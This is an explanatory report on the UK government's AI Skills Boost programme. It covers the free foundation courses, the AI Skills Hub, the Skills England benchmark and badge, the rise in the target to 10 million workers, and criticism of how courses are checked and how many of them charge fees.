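# The UK's free AI training for every adult and its goal of 10 million trained workers by 2030

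## What the government offers and who runs it

On 28 January 2026 Liz Kendall, the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced free short online courses in artificial intelligence (AI) for every adult in the country. She also set a target of 10 million trained workers by 2030, up from the 7.5 million the Prime Minister announced in June 2025. The courses are part of AI Skills Boost, a joint programme of the government, companies, public bodies and business associations. The introductory courses cover everyday uses of AI at work, such as asking a chatbot to draft a letter or getting software to send reminders.

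Ten million people are nearly a third of the UK workforce, according to the government's press release, *Free AI training for all*. The government wants at least 2 million of them to come from small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), businesses with fewer than 250 employees. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, Kendall (2026) described the plans as the biggest of their kind since Harold Wilson's Open University, which teaches by distance learning. A note to the press release compares the roughly 2 million people who hold Open University degrees with the 10 million whom AI Skills Boost is meant to reach. The comparison covers only the number of people, not the amount of training. A degree takes years, while *UK Launches Free AI Training to Prepare 10 Million Workers* (McCann, 2026) reports that the free AI courses range from 20-minute introductions to nine hours of training.

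Kendall announced two other measures in the speech that are separate from the free courses. TechLocal is a four-year, £27 million fund to help employers fill or create up to 1,000 technology jobs and to pay for new AI degrees and graduate traineeships. The AI and the Future of Work Unit is a team of officials who study AI's effects on the labour market and advise ministers on when to act, with help from a panel of academics, employers and trade unionists.

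### Programme, website, standard and award

The scheme includes a programme (AI Skills Boost), a website (the AI Skills Hub), a standard (the AI foundation skills for work benchmark) and an award (the AI foundations badge). Reports on the scheme often treat these four as the same thing.

AI Skills Boost is the widest of them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched it to help workers adapt to AI at work, direct support to the groups that most need it, and spread the use of AI across the economy. The programme has no syllabus of its own. According to DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), it counts every AI course that the founding companies have delivered since June 2025, from first lessons in AI literacy to advanced training for machine learning engineers. This includes courses for the companies' own employees as well as for their customers. By January 2026 the companies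 had reported 1,001,147 course completions, though one person can account for several.

The AI Skills Hub is a website with a searchable catalogue of courses. Visitors who create an account can follow a path of courses suited to them. In *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, an article for the further-education newspaper *FE Week*, Patel (2026) found more than 590 courses there in launch week, from 20-minute modules to full master's degrees. Many entries were links to the providers' own sites. The free AI Skills Boost foundation courses are part of this much larger list.

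The website and the programme also began as separate projects. In November 2025, a written answer to the House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2025), still listed the Hub and the agreement with 11 companies to train 7.5 million workers as two different initiatives. The government combined them in January 2026 by putting the foundation courses on the Hub.

The standard is a short document, Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026). It contains six skills in three domains:

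- **Technical:** writing clear instructions for AI tools, and using the tools for routine tasks.
- **Non-technical:** using simple software that automates work, and adjusting a tool's settings, for instance its tone or its privacy options.
- **Responsible and ethical:** understanding the risks and consequences of using AI, and analysing information with AI tools, which includes checking their output for errors.

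Formally the benchmark applies to England, although adults anywhere in the UK can take the courses.

The badge is a digital award for anyone who completes an AI Skills Boost course that covers all six skills. Holders can show it on a CV or on social media. At launch, 14 courses led to the badge, according to *PwC named delivery partner for government’s AI Skills Boost programme*, an article on the trade site Consultancy.uk.

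An imagined administrator at a small letting agency, who wants help with routine letters, shows how the four fit together. She creates an account on the AI Skills Hub, which makes her a registered learner. In the catalogue she looks for the blue AI Skills Boost mark, which identifies the courses that cover all six benchmark skills, as the current-account provider thinkmoney explains in a public guide. A link takes her to the site of the company that made the course. She finishes it in an afternoon, receives the badge and adds it to her CV. The company includes her course in the completion figures it sends to the government.

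If she takes two more courses from the same company, the programme gains three completions in all but only one worker. Her brother works for Barclays, one of the founding companies, and takes an AI course on the bank's internal system. His course counts towards the programme's total even though he has never used the Hub, and it does not have to meet the benchmark or lead to a badge.

Confusing the website with the programme can produce large errors. *UK Government aims to upskill 10 million workers with AI skills hub* (2026), an article in the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood, credited the Hub with the first million courses. On the same day, PwC UK (2026), the consultancy that operates the site, reported that just over 2,000 users had registered and started learning there in its first seven months. Each would have had to finish about 500 courses for the total to reach a million. Nearly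 all of that training must have taken place elsewhere, on the companies' own platforms, in workshops or inside their workforces.

A July database entry from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, repeats the mistake. *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026) describes the Hub as a national training programme that 23 major technology companies help to deliver. The government's January list has 25 partners, including the National Health Service (NHS), two government departments, the Local Government Association and the Federation of Small Businesses.

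### Who does what

DSIT set the target, signed up the partners and collected their completion figures. It ran the programme until July 2026, when the Prime Minister divided the department's work among other ministries and moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

Skills England, the government body that assesses which skills the English economy needs, wrote the benchmark with the help of industry experts. Smith (2026), who chairs the body, writes in *AI Skills Boost* that the courses chosen for the programme then had to pass an assessment against it. Companies also design new courses around the benchmark. Smith also co-chairs the Digital Skills Council, a group of outside advisers to DSIT. Patel noted that its members include senior figures from Multiverse and techUK, which are both partners in the programme.

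Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, developed the AI Skills Hub with PwC UK, the British arm of the accounting and consulting group. Innovate UK is part of UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body that is the legal controller of the personal data the site collects. Lloyd (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) told the Lords in February that PwC runs the site and handles the data for UK Research and Innovation, using software from Invision Community. By January, PwC's team had also held more than 65 events in cities including Cardiff, Belfast and Bradford, and consulted over 2,000 employers and learners.

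The programme's partners play different roles. The 11 founding companies (Accenture, Amazon, Barclays, BT, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce and SAS) deliver training and report completions. Some of the 13 partners that joined in January 2026, such as Cisco and Multiverse, also have courses to offer. Others can promote the courses to people they already reach. The Confederation of British Industry promised to point its members to them, and the Local Government Association spoke of councils encouraging residents and their own staff to enrol. The government gave the arrival of the NHS, the country's biggest employer, as one of its reasons for raising the target. More partners have joined since, including the accountancy body ICAEW, which offers events and guided training alongside the online courses. ICAEW says the programme's first stage, which runs through 2026, concentrates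 on foundation courses and on workers in SMEs and the public sector.

### Who pays

The partners pay for the courses they supply. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the Commons in April, Narayan (2026), the junior minister responsible, said that industry partners deliver them "at no cost to government". Public money, however, pays for the website through a £4 million contract. The same contract covers research to guide the choice of courses, outreach to attract learners and support for businesses adopting AI, according to Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a Lords answer of the same month. The government also pays the civil servants who manage the partners and maintain the benchmark, though neither minister said how much.

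The foundation courses are free, but Patel found that around 60% of all the listed courses charged a fee. The share varied widely between providers, and only four of the 137 courses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon required payment.

### The government's reasons

Kendall justified the programme by arguing that Britain could win the race to use AI. She ranked its AI industry third in the world, behind the United States and China, but said it should not try to outbuild them in data centres. In her view, the countries that gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies were those that adopted them most widely, which were not always those that invented them. The aim is therefore to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. The government estimated that wider adoption could add up to £140 billion a year to output, but that figure covers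 adoption across the whole economy, not the effect of the training alone.

Kendall also said that "some jobs will go" while others will appear in their place, and that the government has a duty to help people through the change. In her account, training serves both growth and workers, since people who feel able to use AI are more likely to use it at work and are better placed if their job changes.

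This argument holds only if a lack of skill or confidence is one of the things that keep people from using AI. The government's main evidence is that only 21% of UK workers feel confident using AI at work. The figure comes from a survey by the polling company Ipsos, reported in *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026), written with DSIT's support. Ipsos asked 591 people in work, giving a margin of error of about three percentage points. Another 25% said they were unconfident and 49% chose neither description, so the low figure reflects a large undecided group more than widespread worry.

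The survey's age is a bigger weakness than its size. Ipsos carried it out between 29 February and 7 March 2024, almost two years before the government published it, and workplace AI changed a good deal in between. The results still support the case for training. About 84% of the people in work had taken no AI-related training in the previous year. They said the most important skills for using AI at work were understanding the risks, protecting information and judging accuracy. They ranked these above writing good instructions for a chatbot, which many introductory courses teach first.

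The government also cited low AI use among businesses. One in six used AI in mid-2025, and firms with fewer than ten employees were 45% less likely to do so than large ones. The 45% comes from adoption rates of 24.3% for the small firms and 44.4% for the large ones, given in a note to the press release. These rates are hard to reconcile with the one in six, or about 17%, because most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, so the average for all firms should be close to 24%. The figures probably come from different dates or different survey questions. Both are consistent with the government's point that small firms lag behind large ones, which is its reason for the separate SME target.

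Critics dispute whether a website with so many paid courses amounts to free training for all, and whether people with few digital skills can navigate it. They also question how many individuals account for the million completions, for which DSIT has published no breakdown by company or course. In *Liz Kendall’s (almost) all-American AI school*, the *New Statesman* columnist The Pygge (2026) doubted the £140 billion figure and objected that all but one of the recommended courses came from US companies. People also disagree about whether a short course changes how anyone works, and how much it can help those whose jobs AI puts at risk.

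## How the target grew from 7.5 million to 10 million workers

Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, pledged on 9 June 2025, at the start of London Tech Week, that the government and 11 companies would train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030. The target rose to 10 million in January 2026. The government still held to it in November, after a change of prime minister and the abolition of DSIT.

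### The June 2025 pledge

The UK government announced the training pledge in a press release, *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*, that deals mainly with TechFirst, a £187 million digital and AI education programme with four strands. TechYouth (£24 million) was to give 1 million secondary school pupils the chance to learn about technology over three years. TechGrad (£96.8 million) was to fund 1,000 undergraduate scholarships a year and some master's places. TechExpert (£48.4 million) offered up to £10,000 each to 500 doctoral students. TechLocal (£18 million) was seed funding for small firms developing technology products or adopting AI. By January 2026, TechLocal had £27 million and its purpose had changed to creating technology jobs.

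The four sums add up to the full £187 million, so TechFirst had no money left to train the 7.5 million workers. The companies were to supply that training themselves. They promised to offer free materials, over five years, to workers in businesses of every size. The training would cover chatbots and the large language models behind them, with separate courses for industries such as healthcare, finance and manufacturing. SAS, a data-analysis company and one of the 11, also offered businesses access to its AI experts.

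Starmer announced the number before the companies had agreed how to reach it. They were due to meet Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor as technology secretary, later that week to discuss the 2030 target and settle their terms of reference.

At this stage, the training was also offered through employers. *Turning our AI skills ambition into action* (2025), a notice from the technology trade association techUK, said the promised materials would help businesses train their own staff. A person out of work had no obvious way to get them. In *UK to boost 'homegrown talent' in new AI skills drive* (2025), a Reuters report carried by the Oman Observer, Starmer spoke of homegrown talent and said Britain could be "an AI maker and not an AI taker", whereas Kendall later argued, in January, for using AI widely, wherever it came from.

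Nvidia, the American chip company, was not one of the 11 founders, though accounts of the launch sometimes include it. The government named it among the backers of the whole skills drive, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared at the conference with Starmer. Nvidia signed two separate agreements with the government, on training AI specialists and on university research, and it is not on the January 2026 partner list.

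### The AI Skills Hub starts as a marketplace for four industries

One week after Starmer's speech, on 16 June 2025, Innovate UK and PwC launched the AI Skills Hub. PwC's *Innovate UK Launches AI Skills Hub to turbocharge growth in critical industries* (2025) contains no reference to the 7.5 million target. The site's first users were to come from four industries:

- agriculture and food processing
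- construction
- the creative industries
- transport, logistics and warehousing

Innovate UK built the Hub around its existing BridgeAI programme, which gives businesses and AI developers funding and expert advice. Its announcement, republished by Wired-Gov as *Innovate UK launches new AI Skills Hub* (2025), called the site a "digital marketplace" for learning materials and examples of AI in use. Employers and individuals would find training, training providers would find new customers, and AI companies would gain a sales channel. Innovate UK had set out to connect buyers with sellers, and free training for the whole population came later, which helps to explain why so many of the courses that Patel found in launch week charged a fee.

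PwC had surveyed employers in the four industries for UK Research and Innovation, Innovate UK's parent body. More than 73% reported skills shortages in areas such as AI systems, ethics and machine learning. Only 17.3% said resistance from employees was a barrier to training. Cost and the difficulty of finding the right course were bigger barriers. A catalogue can help employers find courses, but it doesn't make paid courses cheaper. Some of the shortages were in specialist skills, such as machine learning, that are not among the six in the later benchmark.

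The two projects stayed separate through the autumn. In October 2025 the UK government's *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap* repeated the 7.5 million figure and confirmed that DSIT led the initiative, with support from Skills England. It accompanied a Skills England report by Nisreen Ameen of Royal Holloway, University of London, which found that many employers, especially small ones, did not know what "AI skills" meant or what their staff needed to learn. The report came with a framework that sorted skills into technical, non-technical and responsible ones. The January 2026 benchmark has almost the same three headings.

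### January 2026: new partners and a higher target

On 28 January the government combined the two projects, opened the Hub to every industry and extended the offer from workers reached through their employers to all adults. The partnership took the name AI Skills Boost, although some members still called it the AI Skills Taskforce or the AI Upskilling Partnership in their statements that day. Thirteen organisations joined the 11 founders, and PwC became the programme's delivery partner.

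The government said in its press release that the arrival of new partners "is enabling government to raise the ambition" to 10 million workers. The table groups the partners by what they had to offer, based on the statements they supplied and the government's description of their roles.

| Kind of partner | Founders, June 2025 | Joined in January 2026 | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, consulting and training companies | Accenture, Amazon, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce, SAS | Cisco, Cognizant, Multiverse, Pax8 | Courses, learning platforms, workshops |
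| Large employers in other industries | Barclays, BT | None | Training for their own staff, help for business customers |
| Business groups | None | British Chambers of Commerce, Confederation of British Industry, Federation of Small Businesses, Institute of Directors, techUK | Access to member firms, events for business leaders |
| Public bodies and councils | None | NHS, Local Government Association, Department for Education, Department for Work and Pensions | Access to public employees, residents and jobseekers |

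The groups overlap, since a technology company is also an employer with its own staff to train. Several founders already had teaching platforms, such as IBM's SkillsBuild and Salesforce's Trailhead. Cisco brought its Networking Academy, which has trained nearly 600,000 people in the UK since 1998. Pax8 had a network of IT providers that serve smaller firms.

Nine of the 13 newcomers were business groups or public bodies, neither of which had been on the founding list. Their addition is the best argument for the higher target. An online course can take another thousand learners at little extra cost, so the supply of courses was probably never the main limit. It was harder to reach people who would not look for a course themselves. The Federation of Small Businesses, whose members include many such people, reported that 46% of small businesses felt they lacked the skills or knowledge to use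 AI well.

The argument accounts for a higher target, but not for the size of the 2.5 million increase. Ten of the 13 new partners supplied a statement for the press release, but none of those ten committed to training a particular number of people. The other three were the NHS, the Department for Education and the Department for Work and Pensions. The NHS was the government's leading example of added reach, but the release included no figure for how many NHS staff would take a course. The government also did not divide the extra 2.5 million among the partners, so an outsider cannot tell whether officials added up what each partner could deliver or chose a round number that the partners made plausible.

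The target grew by a third, but the percentages the government published with the two figures suggest it grew by more than half. The government described 7.5 million as about 20% of the workforce and 10 million as nearly a third, which implies a workforce of 37.5 million in the first case and little more than 30 million in the second. According to PwC's announcement of the Hub, the 2.7 million people in construction make up 8% of the workforce, which implies a total of about 34 million. By that rough measure, the first target was 22% of workers and the second is just under 30%.

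The deadline is still 2030, and courses taken since June 2025 count towards the new target, as they did towards the old one. The increase raises the average needed over five years from 1.5 million to 2 million workers a year.

### Two numbers on one day

Both targets appear in the documents of 28 January. PwC UK's release as delivery partner twice gave the aim as 7.5 million. The UK heads of Accenture and Salesforce also gave 7.5 million, in statements that the government printed beneath its announcement of 10 million. Accenture's statement also had a different timetable, "over the next 3 years", which would end in early 2029.

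The UK government's *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026), a short page introducing DSIT's explainer, correctly describes 10 million as an increase on the 7.5 million that Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced in June 2025. DSIT's explainer, however, is worded as though he had originally announced 10 million.

The most likely explanation is that the target changed late, after some partners had written their statements. The mismatch doesn't seem to reflect a dispute, because PwC and the companies were all promoting the programme. But PwC, the delivery partner, published the old target on the day the new one took effect, and later articles that rely on its release may repeat the old figure.

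The trade association techUK (2026) gave the correct figure and welcomed the expansion. It had long asked the government to build on the Skills Toolkit, a collection of online courses launched in 2020, to which many techUK members had contributed. But it wanted the focus to move from basic digital skills to advanced qualifications that learners can build up in stages. In its first year, the programme has instead concentrated on introductory courses.

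### June 2026: eight more partners, the same target

The next expansion came at London Tech Week in June 2026. Enterprise Nation (2026), a support network for small businesses, reported that it was one of eight new "strategic partners". It named four others:

- Adobe, the software company
- Pearson, the education publisher
- Make UK, which represents manufacturers
- ICAEW, the accountancy body

If no partners had left, the programme then had 33, including PwC. In the same week, BridgeAI, the programme the Hub grew out of, was expanded to £100 million.

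Enterprise Nation's account of the new partners' role is more specific than anything published in January. Partners sit in working groups on training for SMEs, incentives, badges and evaluation. Enterprise Nation says it will share what it learns from its community of 180,000 small business owners with these groups. It will also promote the courses to those owners.

Its own research suggests why the government might want such help. In a survey of 1,320 small businesses, only 22% of owners said they would turn to the government for advice on technology. Most would ask their accountant first. That makes ICAEW a useful recruit, because many owners already consult its members. ICAEW has its own course for them, the GenAI Accelerator, which covers some of the benchmark's skills and adds training for particular branches of accountancy. The survey doesn't show whether accountants who take the course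 will pass on what they learn to their clients.

ICAEW and Make UK, which are helping to deliver the programme, also joined a separate coalition with techUK and other industry bodies. Its members plan to share examples of responsible AI use and hold the government to its wider promises on AI adoption.

This time the target stayed at 10 million when new partners joined. By April the partners had reported 1.7 million course completions. The government had announced the increase from 7.5 million more than four months before the June 2026 conference, but Enterprise Nation's article mistakenly says it took place there.

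### July 2026: DSIT disappears

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 21 July 2026 and reorganised the government on his first day. Enterprise Nation's *PM brings AI to cabinet as tech department merged with business* reported that Kendall lost her post. Burnham abolished DSIT, which was created in 2023. He also abolished the job of technology secretary, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. Kanishka Narayan, who had answered questions about AI Skills Boost as a junior minister under Kendall, kept the AI brief and gained the right to attend cabinet.

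Early reports said that DSIT had merged with the business department. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that its remit had passed to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) under Jonathan Reynolds, with online safety and digital duties going elsewhere. The official fact sheet, published the next day, showed that DSIT's work had been split more widely. The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged culture department. Science and innovation went to DBIST. The fact sheet has no entry for AI skills, and its paragraph on DSIT says only that other departments will take on the remaining functions.

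Three departments have since spoken for some part of the policy, and each has a minister whose duties come close to it.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) has the strongest claim. Kate Dearden has been its Minister for the Future of Work since 21 July, and the UK government's *Minister of State (Minister for the Future of Work)* lists "AI and the workforce" among her duties. On 1 December the department announced the SME Technology Adoption Accelerator, through which 17 technology and finance firms offer small businesses discounts and training. DBIST's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) publicly links the department to the programme by presenting the scheme as building on AI Skills Boost. The firms include at least five of the programme's founders: Barclays, BT, Google, Intuit and Microsoft. DBIST probably also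 oversees UK Research and Innovation now, and with it the body that developed the Hub, because it inherited science policy.

The Cabinet Office could claim responsibility for the training programme through Narayan, who leads the AI Taskforce. Patrick Vallance, the former science minister, chairs this new unit, which is close to the Prime Minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the taskforce is meant to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy and to spread AI through public services. Training millions of workers could be part of that strategy, though the announcement does not list it.

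The Department for Work and Pensions has the weakest claim of the three. It joined AI Skills Boost as a partner in January, but the brief of its employment minister, Andrew Western, is more about jobs and jobseekers than a national training scheme. He is responsible for the labour market, including the impact of AI, according to the UK government's *Minister of State (Minister for Employment)*.

The departments worked in pairs on smaller training projects. Barnsley, in South Yorkshire, became the government's first "Tech Town" in February 2026, a place to test AI in public services, businesses and training. In August, the Cabinet Office announced two schemes for the town's residents and jobseekers jointly with the Department for Work and Pensions. The announcement, *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* (2026), quoted Narayan and Western. In November, four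 more projects shared over £800,000 from an AI Upskilling Challenge Fund. The Cabinet Office announced this funding jointly with DBIST in *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026), which quoted ministers Narayan and Dearden.

Job descriptions and press releases suggest that DBIST is the department most likely to be responsible for AI Skills Boost and Dearden the most likely minister, with Narayan in charge of the strategy around it. However, none of these documents names the department responsible. This matters because DSIT used to collect the partners' completion figures and had promised to monitor the programme's economic returns. A department must now do both for anyone to know whether the target has been met.

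The government kept the target after the reorganisation. Catherine Fookes, a Labour MP, asked the Department for Work and Pensions in November what ministers had discussed about AI and entry-level jobs. In his reply of 16 November, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), Western restated "the ambition of upskilling 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030" and said that every adult in the UK could still use the free courses. He did not repeat the goal of reaching 2 million people in SMEs.

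## Choosing a course and earning the badge

A learner has to finish only one foundation course to receive the AI foundations badge. There were 14 of these courses at launch. Skills England's benchmark does not require an exam or set a pass mark.

Some coverage made the badge sound much harder to get than it is. The Independent's *How to sign up for the UK government’s free AI courses scheme* (2026) says the AI Skills Hub invites users to complete 14 free modules and gives them a badge "once completed", which reads as though they must take all 14. Enterprise Nation told its members in June that a single course is enough if it covers the six skills, which matches the benchmark.

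### From registration to badge

Wade (2026) reported in the thinkmoney guide *Free AI classes now open to every UK adult* that registration took less than five minutes. The learner opens the AI Skills Boost page on the Hub, follows a banner to the catalogue, picks a course, fills in a form and confirms an email address. Patel, however, found that visitors had to create an account before they could open the catalogue.

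The site also asks new users about their industry. *AI Skills Hub*, a critique by the web-writing consultancy Content Design London, listed only four options, the industries for which Innovate UK first built the Hub. None of them covers nurses or shop assistants.

The site uses the answers to suggest courses, and the suggestions can lead a beginner away from the free ones. *The new UK AI Skills Hub essentially provides links to advertisements*, a post on the electric vehicle site evinfo.info, describes a visitor who was shown a £750 film-making masterclass and a £590 advertising course. This is a single hostile account, and other users may have had better suggestions, but neither course could have been one of the 14, which are all free. A learner who wants the badge can ignore the suggestions and look for the blue AI Skills Boost mark.

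The learner then leaves the Hub and takes the course on the provider's site. But the AI Skills Boost programme issues the badge, so the provider or the learner has to send it proof that the course is finished. Neither the benchmark nor the government's launch announcement explains how this works or what counts as finishing, which could mean passing a quiz, opening every page or letting a video run to the end.

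An earlier government scheme defined completion too loosely. Patel recalled that the Skills Toolkit of 2020 counted some courses as complete after a user had spent three minutes looking at a resource. If a provider applied a similar rule to a foundation course, a person could earn the badge without learning much.

### The six skills at work

Skills England's October 2025 framework divided skills by type and by job level (entry, middle and managerial). The benchmark dropped the levels, so a receptionist and a finance director meet the same standard. Smith wrote that the benchmark also drew on two other tools from the same report: a model of the stages in which organisations adopt AI, and a checklist that helps employers find gaps in their staff's skills.

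The six skills are easier to understand in a real job, such as that of the imagined administrator at the letting agency.

**Writing clear instructions.** Suppose a tenant's boiler has broken. If the administrator types "write to the tenant about the boiler", the chatbot has to fill in what happened, when help is coming and how formal to be. It would be better to request a short, polite letter with an apology, the time of the engineer's visit (Tuesday between nine and noon) and a request for the tenant to confirm that someone will be in. Skills England says it included this skill because clearer instructions produce more accurate results.

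**Using AI for routine tasks.** She asks an AI tool to sort the week's repair requests by urgency and summarise a long exchange with a plumber. Skills England gives the examples of drafting messages and organising information.

**Using simple automation software.** She sets up a program that emails tenants three days before their rent is due. The benchmark mentions only using the software, but ICAEW describes the skill more ambitiously, as using and testing "low code" tools, which let people build an automation from ready-made steps with little or no programming. Testing is harder. She would have to check, for example, that tenants who have already paid do not get a reminder.

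**Adjusting a tool's settings.** She switches the chatbot to a formal tone for letters about unpaid rent. She also turns on any setting that stops the provider from training its AI on her conversations.

**Understanding risks and consequences.** She does not paste a tenant's bank details into a public chatbot. When a landlord asks how much notice a tenant must receive, she looks up the law instead of relying on the chatbot's answer.

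**Analysing information.** She gives an AI tool the year's repair bills and asks which building cost the most to repair. She checks the answer against the invoices and finds that the tool counted one twice. Skills England includes checking accuracy, spotting errors and recognising trends under this heading.

The names of the three domains are a poor guide to difficulty. Skills England classes writing a request to a chatbot as technical, but setting up an automation as non-technical. The benchmark doesn't weight the skills, so a course provider can decide how much time to spend on each. Workers in the Ipsos survey ranked subjects such as risks and accuracy highest. These subjects fall mostly under the last two skills, and a course could cover both skills in a few minutes.

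### How the courses were checked

The UK government's *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands* states that a selection of industry courses "have been checked" against the benchmark. Smith used the word "assessed". Neither source specifies who checked the courses, how they did it or how many courses failed. Smith did say that Skills England had worked "rapidly" with technology companies to make sure the courses were good enough, so it was probably closely involved.

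In the same press release, Leon Butler, IBM's chief executive for the UK and Ireland, said IBM was "accredited and aligned with the Skills England Framework". Smith did not call the courses accredited. Accreditation normally means that an outside body has inspected a course or its provider under published rules, but Skills England's benchmark describes skills and has no inspection procedure.

Industry experts also helped with the benchmark. The partners that build courses around it also submit them for approval, according to Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work* (2026). Employers often help to write skills standards because they know what the work involves. But when suppliers are this involved in the standard, outsiders need to know who checked the courses and how.

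The benchmark covers only what a course teaches. It does not set a minimum length, difficulty level or amount of practice, and it has no schedule for rechecking courses when the tools change. A 20-minute course and a nine-hour course would lead to the same badge. If each divided its time equally among the skills, the shorter course would spend three minutes and 20 seconds on each skill and the longer one 90 minutes.

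Later monitoring doesn't appear to fill the gap. In April 2026 Narayan answered a parliamentary question about how the government assesses outside providers of publicly funded AI training. He described evaluations of several other schemes, including apprenticeships, conversion courses for graduates and Skills Bootcamps, which are short, intensive courses for adults. He said only that the government continues to track delivery of AI Skills Boost. Its courses seem to fall outside those evaluations because the partners, not the government, pay for them.

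Critics also object to the choice of skills. In *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'*, Carmi, Duarte and colleagues (2026) argued that the courses train people to be better workers and consumers, and found little in them about people's rights, how to negotiate over the use of AI, or whether to use it at all. The last criticism is too strong, because the benchmark includes deciding when to rely on AI and when to use one's own judgement, and at least one foundation course covers when a business should not use it. The criticism about rights and negotiation is correct for the benchmark. The letting agency's administrator would learn how to check a chatbot's letter, but not what she could do if her employer started using AI to measure her performance.

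Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, objected more broadly, telling the BBC that workers also need critical thinking, leadership and physical skills (quoted in eWeek's *UK Launches Free AI Training for Every Adult in the Country*). No introductory course could teach all of these, and Skills England describes the benchmark as covering only basic skills for simple tools.

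Even as a basic standard, the benchmark has a gap that is likely to grow. Its six skills do not include deciding what an AI agent may do or checking its work afterwards. Agents are programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. In a statement for the launch, Zahra Bahrololoumi, who runs Salesforce in the UK and Ireland, spoke of teaching workers to manage them. The benchmark's automation skill deals with jobs such as sending reminders.

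### The foundation courses

The government's press release did not list the 14 courses. Wade named four foundation courses, and Sage's guide *AI Skills Boost* adds Sage's own course, describing it as one of the Hub's recommended foundation options. Patel named three more free beginner courses on the Hub but did not say whether they led to the badge. The subjects in the table come from the course titles and, for IBM and Sage, from the companies' descriptions.

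| Provider | Course | Subject | General skill or one company's product | Described as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Digital Skills: Artificial Intelligence | Basics of AI | General | Foundation course |
| Google | Introduction to Generative AI | AI that produces text, images and other content | General | Foundation course |
| IBM | Getting started with AI | AI concepts, common uses and writing instructions | General | Foundation course |
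| Microsoft and Founderz | Learn AI for Business Success | AI in business | General | Foundation course |
| Sage | AI Fundamentals for Business | AI concepts, writing instructions and use in daily work | General | Foundation course |
| Amazon | Introduction to Generative AI | AI that produces text, images and other content | General | Free beginner course |
| Google | Gemini for Google Workspace | Google's AI assistant in its office software | Product | Free beginner course |
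| Alan Turing Institute | Mathematics of Machine Learning | The mathematics behind AI systems | General, but specialised | Free beginner course |

McCann reported that the courses take from 20 minutes to nine hours, but reports of the launch did not give a time for each course. The Hub's own wording, which Content Design London quoted, was "20 minutes to a day", which is consistent with McCann's range if a day means a long working day. Wade called the courses from Accenture, Google, IBM and Microsoft some of the "meatier" ones, so they are probably not the shortest.

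Carmi and colleagues wrote that all 14 courses came from large US organisations and taught people to use those organisations' platforms. Sage is a British company, so either the first claim is wrong or Sage's course joined the list later. The second claim matters to the argument that the courses are marketing, but readers can't check it from the course titles alone. Only the Gemini course has a product in its title, and a course without one can still use its provider's software for every exercise.

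The choice of training has widened a little since January. ICAEW's GenAI Accelerator alone covers too few of the six skills to meet the badge's requirement. Adobe and Pearson, which joined in June, sell software or teaching materials that they could turn into courses.

### Two courses in detail

Sage's AI Fundamentals for Business is for people in small firms who have not used AI much. Sage presents it as a practical, low-risk place to start. The course page, *AI in Business*, lists an introduction to the main ideas, five ways to use AI at work, techniques for writing instructions, simple methods for fitting AI into daily tasks and a practical guide to applying the lessons. Other parts are closer to management advice, covering how AI can challenge conventional thinking, how it drives innovation and how to lead its adoption in an organisation.

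The outline matches two of the six benchmark skills well, writing instructions and using AI for routine tasks. It partly covers a third, understanding risks, through its material on responsible use, and according to Sage's guide, the course also explains when AI should not be used. The outline does not specifically mention automation software, settings or checking an analysis for errors. The course may still teach these skills, since an outline written to attract learners may leave out much of the content, but a business owner cannot tell from Sage's description how the course meets the benchmark.

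Sage's guide also gives an example of the kind of change the company hopes for. Tyne Chease, a British food business, used Sage's AI to chase unpaid invoices. According to Sage, automating this one task got the business paid up to seven days faster and saved about 14 hours of administration a week. Sage does not say that anyone at the firm took the course.

IBM's course, which the Hub lists as Getting started with AI, is longer and includes tests. IBM awards its own badge for what appears to be the same material, and the badge's page, IBM SkillsBuild's *Getting Started with Artificial Intelligence*, gives the time needed in hours. Learners study what AI is, how it works and where people commonly use it, then move on to generative AI, which produces text or images. They also practise writing and improving instructions for generative tools.

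To earn IBM's badge, a learner must finish the required courses and score at least 80% in every assessment. IBM offers the badge only to registered users who work with an organisation in its SkillsBuild programme, so someone who arrives from the Hub may not qualify. IBM's rules do not apply to the government's badge, but they are evidence that a free online course for beginners can include a test with a published pass mark.

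### Free and paid listings

PwC UK put the catalogue at more than 660 courses in launch week, while Patel counted more than 590. They may have counted on different days or treated duplicates differently. On either figure, the 14 foundation courses make up little more than 2% of the total. Only selected courses were checked against the benchmark, and Carmi and colleagues reported mistakes about UK law in the full catalogue.

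By Patel's figures, about 354 of the 590 courses (60%) cost money and 236 were free. Microsoft, Google and Amazon supplied 133 of the free courses, more than half. Roughly 350 of the 453 or so courses from other providers (77%) cost money, so learners who wanted to avoid the three big American companies had fewer free courses to choose from.

Sue Pember, policy lead at the adult education network HOLEX, told Patel that users were asked to pay "within a few clicks", although the government had announced free training. Pember thought this could exclude the people who most needed help, who might also struggle to navigate the site. Pember also feared the site could become a way to market expensive courses.

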